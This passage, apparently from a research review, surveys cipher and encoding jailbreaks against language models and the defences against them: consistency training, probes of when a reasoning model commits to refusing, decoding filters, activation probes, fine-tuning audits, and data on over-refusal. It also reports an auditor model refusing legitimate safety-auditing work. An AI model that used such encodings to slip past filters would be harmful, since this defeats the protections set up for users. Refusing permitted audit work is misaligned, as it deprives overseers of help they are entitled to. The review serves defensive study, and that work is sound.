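Suppose the student opens with "Sure", a word to which it assigns a probability of 80%. The teacher, which receives the plain harmful request, assigns it 1%. The difference in log probability is log 80, or about 4.4, and training makes the student less likely to start that way. If the two probabilities match, the difference is zero and there is nothing to correct.

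The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbreak version, and tested them on 100 others. Before training, the jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. After training, they succeeded at most 1% of the time with the on-policy method and at most 4% with recorded replies.

A harder test used an attacker model that practised against each target model. The attacker succeeded 97% of the time on average against untrained models and about 1% of the time or less against models trained on-policy. The paper gives conflicting figures for average attack success against models trained on recorded replies. The figure is 5% in the results section, 87% in the introduction and, by implication, 13% in the abstract, so the size of the on-policy method's advantage is uncertain.

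The effect on capability was clearer. After jailbreak training with recorded replies, GPT-OSS-20B scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The model trained on-policy kept much more of its ability, but not all. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, training with recorded replies lowered the same model's scores on these tests by between 15 and 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by about 7 at most. The on-policy method needs more computation because the student must write new replies at every step and the teacher must score them.

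Han and colleagues trained on requests reworded in plain language, for example as fiction, but not on encoded requests. In principle, ciphers should suit their on-policy method, since a program can produce the pairs of plain and encoded requests, both harmful and harmless. A cipher removes most of the tokens that the two prompts in a pair would otherwise share. Another form of consistency training, which matches the model's internal activations, needs those shared tokens, but the on-policy method doesn't.

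Ciphers would create a difficulty that rewording does not, because the student's reasoning would include decoding steps. A teacher that sees "What is the capital of France?" would assign those steps very low probabilities, because it has nothing to decode. If training compared the reasoning as well as the reply, it would discourage the student from writing out the plaintext, which the student may need to do to decode accurately. A developer could avoid this by comparing only the final replies, or only the tokens after the decoding.

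### How early reasoning models settle on an outcome

Deliberative alignment assumes that a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. Ri and colleagues tested that assumption on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, using several thousand harmful and harmless prompts.

A probe trained on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The word the model wrote at that point barely predicted refusal, so the information was in the activations rather than the text. That information appeared suddenly, as the model finished reading the prompt.

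An early prediction isn't necessarily a fault. Many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, and a model may need no reasoning to tell. The researchers therefore also measured whether later reasoning could change the outcome. They cut each chain of thought short at several points, had the model write eight final replies from each point, and calculated

> variance = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of the eight replies that were refusals. The variance is 1 when refusals and answers are equally common and 0 when all eight agree. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what a model would score if it made the same choice 95% of the time.

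The text often gave a different impression. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the final reply. The rest usually moved the reply in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation did occur, but rarely.

Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, three of the models complied more often, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

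These were open models of 20 billion parameters or fewer, and a much larger model might use its reasoning differently. But the results seriously challenge the idea that a model becomes safer because it weighs a request against a policy. Training on safety reasoning might instead change the model's initial tendency to comply or refuse, and the written argument then follows from that tendency. The over-refusal that STAR-1 caused in three of the models fits that explanation.

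### When the request has to be decoded first

A model can read a plaintext request before it starts reasoning, but if the request is in a difficult cipher, the model may not know what it is until it has decoded it. Any early leaning toward complying or refusing would then have to come from the request's appearance, the surrounding instructions or any fragments the model could already read.

The contrast with plaintext is weaker for ciphers that a model reads fluently, as leading models probably read Base64. Probes by He and colleagues could detect harmful requests in such ciphers, so the model might settle on an outcome as early as it does in plaintext. For harder ciphers, Ri and colleagues cite a parallel from research on question answering, where a model's final answer is often detectable at the start of its reasoning when the question is easy, but much less so when it is hard.

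If the decision to refuse or comply depends on the plaintext, the model may make it soon after writing the plaintext out. Decoding would then provide most of the safety benefit, and the policy discussion that follows might add little. A developer would still have good reason to train the model to restate the request, even if Ri and colleagues are right about what happens afterward.

But an early commitment could also make a cipher attack more effective. A prompt that asks for a reply in a particular form may lead the model to plan how to comply before it knows what the request is. If later reasoning rarely changes that plan, the model might decode a harmful request and comply anyway. This need not happen. In OpenAI's example, o1 began by planning to decode the message silently, as the user had asked, but refused once it had read the message.

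Ri and colleagues' method could show whether a model's refusals depend on the decoded request. An evaluator would give the model encoded harmful requests and matched harmless ones, cut off its reasoning just before and just after the plaintext appears, and sample several replies from each point. If refusals of harmful requests rise sharply between the two points while refusals of harmless ones do not, the model is responding to what it decoded. If neither rate changes, the outcome was already set before the model finished decoding the request.

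## Defences outside the model's own refusal

A developer who can't rely on a model to refuse encoded requests can add a separate check. The check might decode each request before filtering it, monitor the model's internal activations, or inspect customers' fine-tuning data. It can assess the content of a request only if some part of the system can decode the request about as well as the protected model can.

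Some of the highest detection rates come from tests that included no harmless encoded text. As with trained refusal, a high score may mean that the defence blocks anything encoded.

### Decoding with a program

The least compute-intensive way to handle a known encoding is to decode it with an ordinary program. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for Base64 in a prompt, decodes it and passes the plaintext to a classifier. This preprocessing adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per request. Without the decoding, the classifier misses encoded requests because it has difficulty distinguishing them from harmless text.

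*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Base64, shift ciphers and the Zulu language. For a shift cipher, the program tries every shift and keeps the result that looks most like English. The decoded text then goes to Llama Guard 3, which the researchers also fine-tuned on ten kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the share of harmful requests blocked.

| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 alone | With decoding and fine-tuning |
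|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Shift cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

False alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts rose from 0.13% to 1.12%, but all those prompts were in plain English.

Most of the improvement may come from fine-tuning rather than decoding. Across all ten kinds of jailbreak, Llama Guard blocked 57.7% of requests on its own, 76.2% with decoding, 92.3% with fine-tuning and 94.1% with both. Even if the fine-tuned filter blocked every other request, it must have blocked at least 74% of those in Base64, shift ciphers and Zulu to reach 92.3% without decoding. Its fine-tuning data contained only harmful requests, all labelled "unsafe", so it may have learned to block text that looks encoded. Yang and colleagues did not test harmless encoded requests, which would have shown whether it had.

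A program can also decode only the ciphers that its developer wrote rules for. If a user describes a new substitution table in a prompt, a capable model can follow it but the program can't. Decoding such a request requires another model or the protected model itself.

### Decoding with a model

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* proposes a guardrail that moves a request into the form in which models refuse most reliably:

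1. A model rewrites the request in plain English, without answering it.
2. The protected model receives the rewritten request. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal.
3. Otherwise, the protected model answers the original request.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o in both roles, using two attacks that hide a request in a set of images. They hid 90 harmless instructions in the same two ways to measure over-refusal. For comparison, they tested NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia tool that has a language model moderate the conversation.

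| System | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6% | 17% |

Rewriting stopped about as many attacks as NeMo did, with far fewer false alarms. But a harmless request needs at least three model calls instead of one: one to rewrite it, one to answer the rewritten version and one to answer the original. In the tests, another model also judged whether the protected model had refused. Neither attack used a letter cipher, so the results don't show how well rewriting works against ciphers.

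Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested a similar defence more severely. The protected model transcribes any text in an image and restates the request in plain language. A separate filter judges the restatement, and if it passes, the protected model answers the original request. The test used eleven encodings, five in text and six in images, of which only Base64 operates at the level of characters.

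An attack counted as successful if any of the eleven encodings worked for a given request, since a real attacker can choose among them. Suppose each of three encodings works on a different 10 requests out of 100. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30% of requests. In the tests, the attacker's success rate was about four times the average across encodings.

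The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five filters. Without any filter, attacks succeeded on 89% of requests and the model refused 26% of harmless ones. The "second check" also runs the filter on the text before decoding and blocks the request if either version looks harmful.

| Filter | Attack success: filter alone | With decoding | With second check | Over-refusal: filter alone | With decoding | With second check |
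|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44% | 47% | 62% |

Decoding helped most when the filter could not read the request at all. The text-only filters blocked none of the requests hidden in images until the protected model transcribed them, after which they blocked between 67% and 90%. Transcription also made the filters block more harmless images, though the size of the increase depended on the filter. Llama Guard 3's blocking rate rose by 70 percentage points for image attacks and 9 for harmless images. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points.

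Decoding can also remove the cues a filter relies on. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests disguised as programming tasks, but only 21% after the model had restated them in prose, which is why its overall result got worse with decoding. The second check fixed this but raised over-refusal for every filter.

Every setup in the main experiment either let more than 40% of attacks succeed or refused at least 70% of harmless requests. The harmless requests came from a test set designed to sound alarming, so a service would refuse a far smaller share in ordinary use. Both protected models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might decode better. A decoder ten times larger did not remove the trade-off in a test on nine of the eleven encodings. Decoding multiplied calls to the protected model by 2.2 and total time by 1.9.

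### What a filter has to be able to read

The rewriting guardrail's designers recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the protected one. If *M* is the set of encodings that the protected model can use and *F* is the set that the filter or its decoder can read, then the encodings that escape a judgement of their content are

> *M* − *F*

An encoding that only the filter can read does no harm, since the model can't give a useful answer in it. It is harder to make a filter that reads every encoding the model can use, because developers want filters to be small and cheap to run, and each stronger model can use more encodings. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this problem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster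 than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived.

If the request is in cipher but the model replies in plaintext, a filter on the model's output can check the reply without decoding the cipher. In Maskey and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard did far better on GPT-4o's decrypted output than on encrypted input. If the attacker asks for the reply in cipher as well, the output filter has to decode it.

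Another option is to classify requests using the protected model's own activations. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a small classifier on activations from the layer of Llama 3.3 70B where a sentence and its translation produced the most similar activations. They used 73 languages, including 20 ciphers or other encodings, and trained the classifier on half of them. Its accuracy averaged 86.2% on natural languages and 73.1% on the encodings. It was about 120 times faster than the next fastest filter tested, because the protected model had already done most of the computation.

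The classifier generally did better in languages that Llama understood better, as the condition predicts. But it sometimes detected harm well in a language in which Llama could barely tell a positive review from a negative one. Most of the translated test sets contained only harmful requests, so a classifier that tended to label unreadable text harmful would have scored well on them. Verma and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand the input.

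Developers already use classifiers of this kind in production. Cunningham and colleagues combined activation probes with a small separate classifier and set the system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing power. Much of the saving comes from using two stages. The first needs little computing power and can clear most traffic, passing only suspicious conversations to the more demanding second stage, so a cipher that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

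*Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and that the company estimated it used roughly 1% of computing power on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Screening can therefore use little computing power without disrupting most users. However, the average refusal rate is little guide to how often the system refuses harmless requests in cipher, which are presumably too rare to affect it.

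### Fine-tuning services

If a provider offers fine-tuning, a customer can also train the model to use a new encoding, as Li, Sovrano and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 mini. This adds the encoding to *M*, but the provider's filters may not be able to read it.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to test defences against such attacks. In its threat model, an attacker can upload training data, choose settings such as the learning rate and then send requests to the finished model. Each training example may look harmless on its own. The provider can screen the data, add safety examples to the training or monitor the model in use. It can also ask the fine-tuned model to monitor itself, but the attacker may have trained the model to do this badly.

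To keep the service useful, a defence must also let through ordinary requests from customers whose fine-tuning is harmless, while catching harmful requests. CIFR therefore includes six harmless kinds of fine-tuning: two for general conversation and instructions, two for knowledge of proteins, and two that train a model on another model's answers.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on seven ciphers and compared four monitors: OpenAI's moderation classifier, a Claude model instructed to watch the text for hidden messages, the fine-tuned model judging its own input with similar instructions, and a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations. They trained the probe on four of the ciphers and held out the other three.

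| Monitor | Accuracy on harmless fine-tunes | Detection: four ciphers used to train the probe | Detection: three held-out ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | 66–100% | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Separate Claude model | 83–100% | 46–100% | 81–100% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 86–100% | 87–100% | 89–100% |
| Activation probe | 100% | 100% | 97–100% |

The moderation classifier caught almost nothing, presumably because it couldn't read any of the ciphers. The Claude monitor caught every harmful request in the five ciphers that produce visibly encoded text, but only 46% and 81% in the two that hide a message inside ordinary-looking text. It had been instructed to reject encoded messages, so it probably reacted more to the text's appearance than to its meaning.

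The probe did best on held-out ciphers. It detected 96.8% of harmful requests under a new substitution table, 99.3% under a second way of hiding text and 99.5% under a cipher of a different type. The 96.8% figure is high but below the headline claim of more than 99%.

However, all the encoded requests in these tests were harmful. The probe's harmful training examples came from the models trained on ciphers, and its harmless ones came from the other models. A probe that detected only encoded text, or only whether the model had been trained on a cipher, would have scored just as well. This would also explain why the probe's results improved so sharply once its training included a single family of ciphers. The probe experiment by He and colleagues is better evidence that a probe can detect harm itself, because they fitted their probes before the model had learned the ciphers.

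A provider may not mind the ambiguity. Few customers have a legitimate reason to train a model on a private cipher, so flagging all such traffic might do little harm. A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't test attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it.

CIFR gives further evidence that cipher attacks depend on capability. The researchers dropped two stronger ciphers from the benchmark because the fine-tuned model could not produce harmful replies in them. Smaller Llama models reasoned poorly in cipher even after fine-tuning, and the gap between cipher and plaintext narrowed as model size increased. But Li, Sovrano and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did well in a different encoding, so this capability doesn't depend on size alone. The CIFR researchers expect future models to learn harder ciphers.

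### Auditing a model before release

A provider can also test a fine-tuned model before giving the customer access. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. It could read the training data, query both the original and fine-tuned models, run a test of harmful requests and write programs. It then scored the risk from 0 to 10.

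For the cipher attacks, the auditor worked out the encoding from the training data, wrote its own encoded questions and decoded the replies. These models had looked relatively safe in ordinary safety tests because they gave harmful answers only to questions in cipher. Across eight kinds of attack, two of them ciphers, the auditor detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected both cipher attacks at least some of the time, but had more trouble encoding and decoding the cipher hidden in poetry. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes.

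A basic audit cost about $1, while an average fine-tune cost $120. With no false alarms, a separate agent reviewing the results of ten audits detected 49.4% of attacks, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

The auditor has to meet the same condition as a filter. OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen 2.5 72B were worse than Sonnet 4 at drawing out the harmful behaviour. A capable auditor can also fail because of its own safeguards. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet because the stronger Claude Opus 4 refused to work with some dangerous subjects and with explicit cipher content. Some of the false alarms had a real cause, since harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals.

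### External defences and trained refusal compared

Trained refusal has an advantage in coverage because the same model reads the request and decides whether to refuse it, so *M* − *F* is empty by definition. But a model can read a harmful request and still answer it, and a separate filter may catch what the model lets through.

A second defence adds less protection the more often it fails on the same requests as the first. If trained refusal and a filter each miss 20% of harmful requests, and their errors are independent, 4% get past both. But an unfamiliar cipher can defeat both at once, and then the filter adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, which favours combining different kinds of defence.

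False alarms accumulate in the opposite way. If the model wrongly refuses a share *p* of harmless requests and the filter independently blocks a share *q*, users lose

> 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

of their harmless requests. Two rates of 5% become nearly 10%. A filter can't undo the model's own over-refusal, so a developer who adds one may want to train the model to refuse less readily.

External defences are usually easier to update than trained refusal. A developer can add a decoding rule in an afternoon, or retrain a filter on a few examples of a new attack, as in *Rapid Response*, without changing the main model. Changing trained refusal means fine-tuning the model again and checking that it has kept its other capabilities. A probe is harder to update than a rule or filter but easier than trained refusal. It takes little compute to train, but the developer has to refit it for each new base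 model, although CIFR's probe kept working across different fine-tunes of the same base model.

Filters also protect only models that the developer hosts, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without a filter. For a hosted model, the developer's main recurring task is to check which encodings each new version can read and whether the filter can still read them.
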